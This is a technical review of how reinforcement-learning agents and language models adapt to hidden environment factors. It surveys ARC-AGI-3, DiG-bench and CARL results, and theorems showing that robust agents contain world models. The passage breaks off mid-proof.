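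AdA's tasks came from a space of more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, so a test task was almost certainly new. However, even the hand-designed test tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks. No experiment at this scale measured performance on a wholly new kind of rule.

In-context reinforcement learning means adapting through the history in the network's input or memory, without changing its weights. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained an agent to do this on hundreds of thousands of MDPs with randomly generated transition and reward tables. The agent saw the state but had to learn both tables by acting. With enough training tasks, it could also learn kinds of tasks that were not in the training set.

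More varied training made the agent better at new tasks but slower to adapt to each one. This may be because an agent needs at least two yes-or-no outcomes to tell 4 equally likely domains apart, but about 20 to tell a million apart. Broad training therefore has a drawback when episodes are short, and an agent with narrower training may score higher if only the first few steps are counted.

### What settles inside a recurrent policy

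Li and colleagues examined the internal state of recurrent policies trained with the RL² protocol on partially observed mazes and on Procgen games such as CoinRun, Heist and Jumper. They used three kinds of recurrent network and two training algorithms, PPO and a gradient-free evolutionary method.

In each case, once an agent had found a solution to a new task and was repeating it, its internal state traced the same closed loop in every episode. When the experimenters disturbed either the environment or the internal state, the loop soon re-formed. Such a stable loop is called a limit cycle.

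Li and colleagues measured stability by running two copies of the agent and environment that differed by a tiny disturbance. They averaged $\log(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$ over 1,000 steps, where $\delta_t$ is the distance between the copies at step $t$. A negative average means the copies converge. For example, if the distance halves at every step, the average is −0.69, and a disturbance of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00001 in ten steps. The averages were mostly negative for trained policies and positive for random networks.

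The loops arise because the environment resets after every episode. An agent that has settled on a solution receives nearly the same observations in each one, so its internal state repeats too. Different tasks supply different observations, which give the loops different shapes. Li and colleagues also report that similar behaviours correspond to similarly shaped loops.

They suggest that the loops help recurrent policies generalise by damping irrelevant variation. The evidence is indirect, because random networks are a weak comparison. A recurrent agent that had memorised its training mazes would also repeat its routes and might show the same loops. Comparing policies trained on few and many levels would test the idea. The measurements also describe the phase after the agent has identified its task, so they show more about how it retains that information than about how it identifies the task.

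### Language models in games without instructions

Large language models also have a very broad training distribution, but it consists of text. They learn to predict this text, which Zhu points out contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. Further training then teaches them to reason and act. In a new game, such a model adapts by using its history, which it receives as text.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds, some with random transitions, built to test this kind of learning. An agent first explores a world without reward and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tests: filling in a hidden part of a scene, reaching a target arrangement, or detecting when a rule changes.

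The study tested 517 people and used their 80th-percentile score on each problem as the human benchmark. All five models tested (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B) scored below it. Resets made up 12.5% of people's actions, and people often repeated the same moves afterwards, as one would to check a hypothesis. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also tended to keep predicting from the rules they had first inferred, even after recognising that new observations contradicted those rules. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

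#### ARC-AGI-3

Progress since then is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based visual games. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent never receives instructions or an objective, so it must infer both the transition rules and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. *VISTA* (2026) describes these levels as sharing mechanics but adding new objects, layouts or constraints, so an agent can carry what it learned from one level to the next.

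An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. Under the rule at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, completing a level with twice as many actions as the human baseline earned 25%. Every model tested at that point scored below 1%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By November, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *VISTA* described a scoring rule in October that allows up to 115% on a level for beating the human baseline, so the March and November figures are not strictly comparable, but this difference cannot explain a rise of this size.

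Memory made a large difference to these scores. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second set-up also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses this reasoning when it grows too long.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
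| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later scores for the standard set-up come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's list omits the set-up used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the model's lower score on the standard set-up implies that it was the second one.

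Within each row the weights are the same, so the gap comes from what the model can retain and how the test is run. The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far by crediting the set-up alone. Even with its reasoning preserved, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% in July, far from 100%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Its official score was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a smaller gain than these figures imply, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

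ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. This resembles an explicit estimate of the hidden factor, but written as rules instead of a vector. Because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, one clear observation can settle a question about a rule that would take many observations to settle in a noisy environment.

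#### DiG-bench

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) removes the visual side of the problem by presenting each state of its 70 games as a short string of characters. The games hide both the rules and the goal. In one game, the player knows how to build a bridge but finds it too short for the next barrier. The player can discover, by experimenting in a sandbox, that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length.

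At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of the 70, the most of any model tested on the full set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18. When Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no strategy, it beat 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox. This is equivalent to comparing an agent with an oracle that receives the factor values, and it shows that Gemini could nearly always plan a solution once it knew how the game worked.

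The tests ended in August, before the release of GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, and most models played each game only once. The results still help to interpret ARC-AGI-3. Battleday and colleagues converted five of its games to text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. The same model had scored 0.37% on the visual benchmark in March, so part of the difficulty there was probably in perceiving the games rather than inferring their hidden rules.

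### Transfer or coverage

An agent may succeed in a new domain because it trained on something similar, or because it worked out the domain's rules during the episode. These explanations are hard to tell apart when there are many training domains. With ten factors of five values each, there are 9,765,625 possible domains, and a million random draws include about 10% of them. An agent that succeeds in the other 90% must be doing more than recalling whole domains it has memorised. But during training it has seen each combination of values for any three factors about 8,000 times, so it may never have faced an unfamiliar interaction between factors.

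*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argued that the reasoning of frontier models was still limited by the knowledge their training covered. A case from the following months, reported by The Decoder, supports a similar conclusion about software built around a model. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a set-up written by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 environment, and the people who wrote it had done much of the inference. With this set-up, the model scored 97.1% in that environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

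DiG-bench similarly compares Opus 5 with Prime Agent, a product that runs Opus 5 with extra tools. Prime Agent had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench it did no better than Opus 5 in the basic set-up. Its tools may have been fitted to ARC-AGI-3, or they may help with images and long records, which matter less in short text games. The result shows that near-perfect performance on one set of hidden-rule games does not necessarily carry over to another.

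Researchers who control an agent's training domains can run a cleaner test. They can increase the number of training domains while keeping their range fixed, then measure performance in test domains well outside that range. If performance rises, the agent has learned something from the extra domains that is more general than the right response to nearby cases. If it rises only when new training domains lie closer to the test domains, coverage is the simpler explanation. The large experiments varied the number of tasks, but a larger pool also contains more tasks close to any given test task, so they do not separate more general learning from better coverage.

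Outside researchers cannot run this test on commercial language models, because the training data are not public. They can instead write a rule that contradicts what experience suggests, such as keys that swap their effects after the third move, and record each action. An agent that relies on coverage should keep acting on the familiar rule, while one that infers should make the same mistake at first but correct it soon after the first observation that reveals the change. AutumnBench's rule-change test is close to this design, although the 2025 models held on to old rules especially often in a different test, which asked them to fill in a hidden part of a scene. The record of individual moves is better evidence than a total score such as ARC-AGI-3's, which does not show when an agent corrected itself.

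## Telling the agent the factor's value

If a factor can be measured, the agent can be told its value instead of having to infer it. For example, a robot can weigh a block on a scale before pushing it, and a simulator can report the exact friction of a floor. In experiments, telling the agent the value often helps, but sometimes it makes no difference, and occasionally the agent does much worse, even though in principle it could ignore the value.

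### What the CARL experiments found

Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) studied the question in *Contextualize Me* using CARL, their benchmark of 20 familiar tasks with 145 adjustable factors. The tasks range from balancing a pole to playing Super Mario and designing RNA molecules. Almost all the factors (99%) affect transitions and only 4% affect rewards, so results on CARL mostly concern changes in physics. The experimenter chooses whether the agent sees the factors' values.

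Benjamins and colleagues first measured how much worse an agent performs when it doesn't know the factor's value. In cart-pole, they drew 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75 (the standard length is 0.5). They trained one general agent on all of them without telling it the lengths, and a specialist for each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and finished about 40% fewer episodes. In Pendulum, where the agent swings up a rod and balances it, the gap was smaller.

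Informed agents had the factor's value appended to their observation. For a simulated walker, the viscosity of its surroundings ranged from 1 to 2.5 times the default. The informed agents learned faster and reached a higher return than the uninformed one, which also failed more often in the test. Some informed agents received every adjustable factor, including those that never changed, while others received only the viscosity. Only the agents given viscosity alone avoided a large drop in performance in the test. In Pendulum, with lengths from 1 to 2.2 times the default, knowing the length made no meaningful difference to the average return.

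The Pendulum result is compatible with a theorem in the same paper, which shows that there may be no policy that is optimal in every domain unless the policy receives the factor. The proof relies on a conflict state, meaning a state that occurs in two domains but has a different best action in each. In the paper's example, the same action earns a reward of 10 in one domain and 1 in another. If a family of domains has no conflict state, one policy can be optimal in all of them. The theorem also covers only policies without memory, and it does not estimate how much an uninformed agent loses.

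### Why the value may add nothing, or do harm

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) found that telling the agent the factor's value helped, hurt or made no difference, depending on which of four CARL tasks it was learning. The table gives the area under the reward curve during training, averaged over 10 seeds, so a higher number means the agent learned faster or better.

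| Task | Factor and its training values | Uninformed agent | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Time between steps, 0.007 to 0.057 | 287,170 | 283,847 |
| Pendulum | Rod length, 0.07 to 1.58 | −115,649 | −80,745 |
| Mountain car | Engine power, −5 to 5 | 1,722 | 1,104,599 |
| Ant | Torso mass, 25 to 75 | 57,552 | −20,673 |

The cart-pole scores are nearly equal, probably because one way of balancing suits every time step in the range. In Benad and colleagues' benchmark, informed and uninformed agents also had the same normalised score, 0.71, on tasks where only ordinary physical factors vary, such as gravity and motor strength.

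In Pendulum, knowing the length helped in the experiment by Ndir and colleagues, who varied it more than twentyfold, but not in the CARL experiment by Benjamins and colleagues, who varied it only 2.2-fold. Whether knowing a factor helps therefore seems to depend on its range as well as on the task.

An agent that isn't told the factor's value may also be able to see it. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on images of cart-poles with various pole lengths. The agent wasn't told the length, which is visible in every image, but it matched expert agents on new lengths within the training range.

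When the agent needs the factor's value, it still has to learn how to use it, and a few training values may not be enough. The robot that slides blocks to a target 1 m away must give a 1 kg block a shove of 2 N·s and a 4 kg block a shove of 8 N·s. If it trains on only those two masses, its network could learn to double the mass, or it could learn to use 2 N·s below 2.5 kg and 8 N·s above. Both rules earn full reward in training. For a 6 kg block, doubling the mass gives the correct shove of 12 N·s, but the other rule gives 8 N·s and the block stops after 0.44 m.

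The ant's result is harder to explain. Its torso mass values are much larger than typical joint angles, so they may have dominated the network's input. Training lasted only 30,000 steps, and Ndir and colleagues used the same learning settings for every agent, although Biedenkapp notes that appending a factor can require very different settings. The result may therefore reflect how hard this network was to train more than how useful it is to know the mass.

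### Building the value into a world model

Prasanna and colleagues compared appending the value with building it into the world model of Dreamer, which trains its policy on imagined episodes. Dreamer's memory $h_t$ normally depends on its previous memory, a sampled hidden state $z_{t-1}$ and the last action. The modified version adds the factor $c$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, z_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, c)$$

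The parts of the model that predict observations and rewards also receive $c$, as do the policy and value networks. Appending $c$ to the observation instead is less reliable because imagined episodes contain no observations, so the model has to keep $c$ in its hidden state. If it fails to, the policy loses access to $c$ too.

Each agent trained on 100 values of the factor. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² in training and from 0.98 to 19.6 m/s² in the test. Pole length ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 in training and from 0.1 to 1.0 in the test. The walker's motor strength ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 in the test. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches an expert trained in or near the test domain. The table gives extrapolation scores over 10 seeds.

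| Task and factor | Agent observes | Trained on default only | Value hidden | Value appended | Value built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, gravity | Images | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Cart-pole, pole length | Images | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| Walker, motor strength | Measurements | 0.479 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Walker, motor strength | Images | 0.461 | 0.571 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
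| Walker, gravity and motor strength | Measurements | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |

Within the training range, hiding the value lowered scores only slightly, and every agent with varied training scored at least 0.92. Outside that range, the agent with the pole length built in scored 0.374, more than double the uninformed agent's score but still far below an expert's. The uninformed agent did best in the last row, possibly because both numbers supplied to the informed agents were outside the range they had trained on.

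The images the models generated help to explain the result for pole length. When the pole was longer than any in training, the model with the appended value drew the longest pole it had trained on, while the model with the built-in value added some pixels to the top. When Prasanna and colleagues gave the model with the built-in value a false length, the pole in its image changed to match, so this model had learned to treat length as separate from the rest of the scene.

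### When an action's effect reverses

If a motor runs backwards, the agent needs the opposite policy, and no compromise will do. Benad and colleagues prove that a memoryless policy that does not receive the factor must then do badly in at least one domain. Let $J_+(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ with a normal motor and $J_-(\pi)$ its return with a reversed one. Reversing the motor has the same effect as reversing every action, so $J_-(\pi) = J_+(-\pi)$, where $-\pi$ always does the opposite of $\pi$. Assume that a policy and its opposite cannot both do well with a normal motor, so that their returns add up to at most $2\Delta$. Then

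$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(J_+(\pi) + J_-(\pi)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J_+(\pi) + J_+(-\pi)\big) \le \Delta$$

and the return in at least one of the domains is no more than $\Delta$.

Suppose a cart earns 1 for each step to the right and 0 for each step to the left, over 20 steps. A policy that presses "right" with probability $p$ averages $20p$ with the normal motor and $20(1-p)$ with the reversed one, so it averages at most 10 with one of them. An agent told which motor it has earns 20 with either. An agent with memory averages 19.5 across the two, because it can tell from its first press which motor it has.

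The argument also holds only if reversing the actions undoes the agent's progress. If the agent earned the same reward for moving the cart in either direction, it could repeat one action and do well in both domains.

#### Letting the factor set the weights

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs some of another network's weights. It suits tasks where motors may be reversed, because it lets the factor change how the policy uses its other inputs. In the simplest case, the right action is $c\,s$, where $s$ is the state and $c$ is 1 or −1. A hypernetwork can output $c$ as the weight that multiplies $s$.

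Benad and colleagues prove that an ordinary network with $s$ and $c$ as inputs cannot compute this product exactly if $c$ can take any value in a range. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It does not apply to a switch with only two positions. For any state between $-K$ and $K$, the expression

$$|s + Kc| - K$$

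equals $s$ when $c = 1$ and $-s$ when $c = -1$, and two ReLU units can compute it. With a simple reversing switch, any advantage of the hypernetwork must therefore come from how easily it learns the rule, or from how well it copes with an uncertain estimate of $c$.

The method that Benad and colleagues propose does have to estimate the factor:

1. An LSTM reads a short window of recent steps and outputs eight numbers.
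2. A hypernetwork turns these numbers into the weights of a small module called an adapter.
3. The same adapter goes into three networks, which predict the next change in the state, choose actions and estimate their values.
4. Errors in predicting the state train the LSTM and the hypernetwork. The reward does not affect either of them.

The table gives normalised scores across training, interpolation and extrapolation domains. The recurrent agent is Amago, a general-purpose method that adapts through its memory. The Decision Adapter (Beukman et al., 2023) uses hypernetworks that receive the factor's true value.

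| Agent | Source of the factor's value | Tasks where one policy can suffice | Tasks that need different policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Recurrent agent | Inferred | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Value appended | Supplied | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | Supplied | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Shared hypernetwork | Inferred | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Appending the factor's value raised the score by 0.33 in the tasks that need different policies and not at all in the others. Most of that gain is possible without measuring the value, since the recurrent agent scored within 0.01 of the agent given it. The shared hypernetwork scored 0.07 higher than the recurrent agent, but it trained 79% more slowly than a simpler version that appends the inferred numbers to the state.

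The eight numbers contained less information about the true factors than the simpler version's did, yet the agent received more reward. In a task with varying mass and a reversible motor, the method gave similar numbers to different masses but different numbers to the two motor directions. The motor's direction determines which way the agent should push, while similar pushes work for many masses. An exact measurement can therefore give the policy detail it does not need.

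### What an inferred value should capture

Ndir and colleagues go further in leaving out unnecessary detail, arguing that an agent with only one attempt needs to know only what matters to its own policy, whereas an agent that will keep learning may need a fuller picture of the environment. Their encoder turns 20 past transitions into two numbers. They train it on the errors of the policy and value networks, much as PEARL trains its encoder on value errors. During testing, the encoder uses only transitions from the current episode.

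They compared it with an encoder that first learned to predict the next state and then stayed fixed while the policy trained. In the scores below, 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches an agent trained only on the factor's default value. Each pair lists the interpolation score first, then the extrapolation score.

| Task | Training range | Test range | Encoder trained on prediction | Encoder trained with the policy |
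|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, time between steps | 0.007 to 0.057 | 0.002 to 0.2 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 1.05 / 1.09 |
| Pendulum, rod length | 0.07 to 1.58 | 0.01 to 10 | 0.47 / −0.48 | 1.01 / −0.03 |
| Mountain car, engine power | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.32 / −0.12 |
| Ant, torso mass | 25 to 75 | 1 to 100 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 1.04 / 1.06 |

Training the encoder with the policy worked better in every task except mountain car, the only one where the factor could reverse an action's effect, because a negative engine power drives the car backwards. The exception fits Benad and colleagues' choice to train their encoder on prediction alone, though a single task is weak evidence. Mountain car also gives little useful reward until the car reaches the hilltop, so the policy's errors may have given the encoder little information about the engine.

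The ant's higher score probably does not come from a better estimate of its mass. Ndir and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the mass from the encoder's two numbers. The mean squared error was 1,108 for the jointly trained encoder and 1,222 for the encoder trained on prediction. They take this as a sign that joint training captures the mass better. But always guessing the average would give an error of only 991 over the test masses and 292 over the training masses, so neither encoder's output was much use for recovering the mass.

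### Generating data for nearby values

All of these informed agents trained on at least five values of the factor. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) trains on one and uses calculus to approximate the domains at nearby values. It builds on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the reward it earns plus the discounted value of what follows. The paper's context-enhanced Bellman equation applies this to the approximate domains.

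Suppose the training value is $c_0$, the next state is $s' = f_c(s, a)$ and the reward is $R_c(s, a, s')$. For a nearby value $c$, the method uses

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar{s}' &= s' + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0)\\
\bar{r} &= r + \left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right)(c - c_0)
\end{aligned}$$

with every derivative taken at $c_0$. The agent takes a step from its stored experience, picks a nearby $c$, adjusts the next state and reward, and trains as if the step had happened there. The policy receives $c$ as an input.

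For example, a block that leaves the robot's hand at 2 m/s slides $4/(20\mu)$ metres, which is 1 m at a friction of $\mu = 0.2$. The derivative at $\mu = 0.2$ is −5, so the method shortens the slide by 5 cm for every increase of 0.01 in friction. Suppose the reward is minus the remaining distance to a target at 1.2 m. At a friction of 0.22, the method lowers the reward from −0.2 to −0.3, while the true reward is −0.29.

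| Friction | Generated slide | True slide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.22 | 0.90 m | 0.91 m |
| 0.24 | 0.80 m | 0.83 m |
| 0.30 | 0.50 m | 0.67 m |
| 0.40 | 0.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.50 | −0.50 m | 0.40 m |

Doubling the change in friction from 0.02 to 0.04 nearly quadruples the error, from 0.9 to 3.3 cm. At a friction of 0.5, the generated block slides backwards.

Thresholds cause a different failure. A push of 8 newtons does not move a block that needs 10, even if the floor is slightly smoother, so the derivative is zero. The generated data would show the block staying still even on ice, where it would actually slide. A reversing switch has no nearby values from which to calculate a derivative.

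Chapman and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy and smooth transitions and rewards, the error in the estimated action values grows at most with the square of $c - c_0$. In a grid world with a cliff, where the factor was the chance of slipping, the measured error followed this pattern. The proof also limits how far ahead the agent can look. If a small change in the state causes at least as large a change in the next state, and the policy's actions can change as fast as the state does, the discount factor must be below 0.5, whereas typical values are closer to 0.99.

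The experiments suggest that the method can work beyond these conditions. Chapman and colleagues compared it with ordinary training at a single value, and with domain randomisation that collected real data from nearby domains. When they varied gravity and the target torque in a pendulum task, the method's generated data and the real data both consistently outperformed ordinary training. The generated data did much better than the real data at target torques above 0.6. When a simulated cheetah had to run at a given speed, generated and real data performed similarly, but ordinary training was best for targets above 2.6. When an ant had to walk in a given direction, generated data did worse than real data for some directions.

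The method needs the derivatives of the transition and reward functions, which an engineer with the equations or a suitable simulator can supply. It also assumes that the agent sees both the state and the factor. In a POMDP, the agent would have to apply the correction to a state it cannot see.

### Values that someone has to supply

Biedenkapp argues that researchers should stop treating the factor as just another input, and proposes three directions for research. One is to handle factors that the environment imposes separately from those that the agent influences. This distinction could help in designing a network, but how a factor is classified can depend on the point of view. Biedenkapp notes that other agents count as imposed if they follow a fixed plan, and as influenced if they react to the agent.

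Another proposal, from Biedenkapp, is to handle slow and fast changes in separate parts of the network. Biedenkapp reports no experiments. The natural comparison would be with a well-tuned recurrent agent, which can already retain some information longer than the rest.

The most persuasive proposal is to tell the agent the values of abstract factors, such as its role in a team, its budget or the law where it operates. A self-driving car that leaves Germany may go from a motorway with no general speed limit to one with a limit, while the road, the tyres and the engine stay the same. The car can't detect this change from its recent motion, and testing for a limit by driving fast would be unacceptable. If the car is told the limit, it doesn't have to infer it, but it must still have learned how to obey such a limit.

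## What an agent that succeeds across a family must have learned

A driver who learns of a new speed limit, or a robot that learns a block's mass, can use that value only with some knowledge of how the environment works. Several theorems generalise this observation. Each shows that if an agent performs well across a large enough set of domains or goals, its choices or its memory contain enough information to reconstruct part of the environment.

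### Reading a causal model from an agent's bets

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision in an environment with several variables. A new domain is an intervention on these variables, such as setting one to a fixed value, shifting it by a fixed amount, or choosing at random between such changes. The agent knows which intervention has occurred.

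In an example warehouse, a block's material affects its roughness. The agent bets on whether a block is rough or smooth without seeing it, and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An experimenter wants to find $p$, the probability that a concrete block is rough, from the agent's bets alone.

The experimenter announces a lottery. With probability $q$, the block will be concrete, with its roughness left to the usual process. Otherwise, someone will polish the block smooth. The block is then rough with probability $qp$, so the agent should switch its bet to "rough" when $qp$ passes 0.5:

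$$q_{crit} = \frac{1}{2p}$$

| Announced $q$ | Chance that the block is rough, if $p = 0.8$ | Best bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.40 | Smooth |
| 0.600 | 0.48 | Smooth |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.650 | 0.52 | Rough |
| 1.000 | 0.80 | Rough |

If the agent switches at 0.625, the experimenter can infer that $p = 0.8$. A similar lottery for wooden blocks, with roughening instead of polishing, might show that only 20% of them are rough. Setting the material therefore changes the roughness, so the material must be a cause of it. Records of ordinary blocks could not establish this, because the same records could arise if roughness determined the material.

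Richens and Everitt prove that this procedure works in general under three main conditions:

1. The agent's decision does not affect the environment.
2. The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
3. The agent decides optimally under every mixture of these interventions, on every variable.

The decisions then determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the utility, including those the agent never observes. The experimenter has to know the utility function, but not how the agent learned or what kind of network it uses. The theorem covers almost all environments. The exceptions involve exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

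A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the agent in the example may fall short of the best expected utility by up to 0.05, it could switch anywhere between $q = 0.594$ and $q = 0.656$. The experimenter can then conclude only that $p$ lies between 0.76 and 0.84. For small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

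The theorem's third condition, that the agent succeeds under interventions on every relevant variable, is far stronger than anything a benchmark tests. CARL, for example, varies only a few factors over limited ranges. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model, but they do not prove how much such an agent must have learned.

The first condition excludes most of reinforcement learning, where a push moves the block and so changes later rewards. Richens and Everitt thought this condition mainly simplified their proofs. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan then extended the result to sequential problems with "mediation", meaning that an action affects the reward through the state. They model a POMDP as a causal diagram that repeats at every time step, with one decision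 and one reward per step. The choice between a gentle and a hard push then depends on all its possible consequences. As in the original result, the agent knows which domain it is in.

### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent sees the state, acts deterministically, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

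Suppose that a push moves a block with unknown probability $p$, and the agent must make ten pushes from the same starting position. Before the first push, it presses one of two buttons. Button A wins if the block moves at most $k$ times, and button B wins if it moves more than $k$ times. If $p$ is 0.7, the chances are:

| $k$ | A wins | B wins | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
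| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

An optimal agent first presses A at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 7/10 for $p$. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could first press A at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. With $m$ attempts, the error is at most

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and an optimal agent, this limit is 0.14 with ten attempts and 0.014 with a thousand. At $\delta = 0.9$, where the agent need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, the limit with a thousand attempts is still only 0.046. The experimenter can therefore use long goals to recover an accurate model from an agent that often fails, provided that the agent achieves at least that fraction of the best possible success rate on every goal used. Rare transitions are an exception, because a small absolute error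 can still be large compared with their probability.

Richens and colleagues prove that when goals end after one step, even an optimal agent's choices place no useful limit on any single transition probability. For example, if an agent always picks the push that is most likely to move the block, the experimenter learns which push is better but not whether it works 90% or 9% of the time.

The experiments also included agents that violated the theorem's main assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, however long it had trained. The experimenters could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal depth that the agent could handle with little average loss.

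Succeeding at many goals requires less causal knowledge than succeeding under many interventions. Suppose the temperature and friction of a block's surface change together. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the joint probabilities of the next temperature and friction, even if it doesn't know which affects the other. It needs to know the direction of the effect only if someone changes one of them directly, for example by oiling the surface.

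### When the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues left open whether their result holds under partial observability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version for agents that act at random and do not see the state. This version requires $\delta$ below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two buttons would always achieve at least half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about $p$.

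In an example with $p = 0.35$, 20 attempts and $\delta = 0.2$, the agent must favour button B up to $k = 5$ and button A from $k = 8$, but may favour either at $k = 6$ or $k = 7$. The estimate of $p$ is therefore 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. By moving at random, the agent will eventually make all the required attempts, so the only decision that matters is which button it presses first. The goals refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it.

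Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. If all states look alike, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the hidden transitions. Rewarding speed may also invalidate the result, because moving at random might no longer be optimal. This matters because most reinforcement learning agents discount later rewards and so favour speed.

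Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent acts deterministically. In the button example, there are 120 possible orders in which the block can move exactly seven times out of ten. The simpler version offers the agent just two sequences. Suppose it prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. If it is optimal, then

$$(1-p)^4 \le p \le (1-p)^3$$

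so $p$ must lie between about 0.28 and 0.32.

### When the agent does not know the domain

In all of these results, the agent receives a description of its task or domain, and the experimenter recovers a model by changing that description. Richens and Everitt argue that their conclusion also covers agents that achieve low regret without a description, since such an agent could receive one and ignore it. This is correct, but it applies only where low regret is possible without the description. In the betting example low regret is not possible without it, because an agent that does not know $q$ cannot change its bet when $q$ changes.

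*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to infer the domain from experience. The agent sees the ordinary state and its goal, but not the domain, which stays fixed throughout the episode. Its actions depend only on its goal and its memory, which can be any function of the history.

For example, suppose a robot gets one chance to shove a block on a table. The block is light in one domain and heavy in the other, and each weight needs a different shove. On its way to the table, the robot passes a display that shows the weight, but it can't see the display from the table. Everything it sees at the table is the same in both domains, so it must remember what the display showed to succeed in both.

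The theorem applies if two domains share such a state and meet two conditions. Every policy that is close enough to optimal must reach the shared state, at a set time in each domain, with probability at least $\rho$. The good actions in one domain must also be entirely different from the good actions in the other, and each must be better than every alternative by at least $g$. If $T$ is an upper limit on the time of arrival, the agent's memory must differ between the domains whenever its loss in each is below

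$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma^{T} g$$

The loss is relative to the best policy for that particular domain. The proof has three steps:

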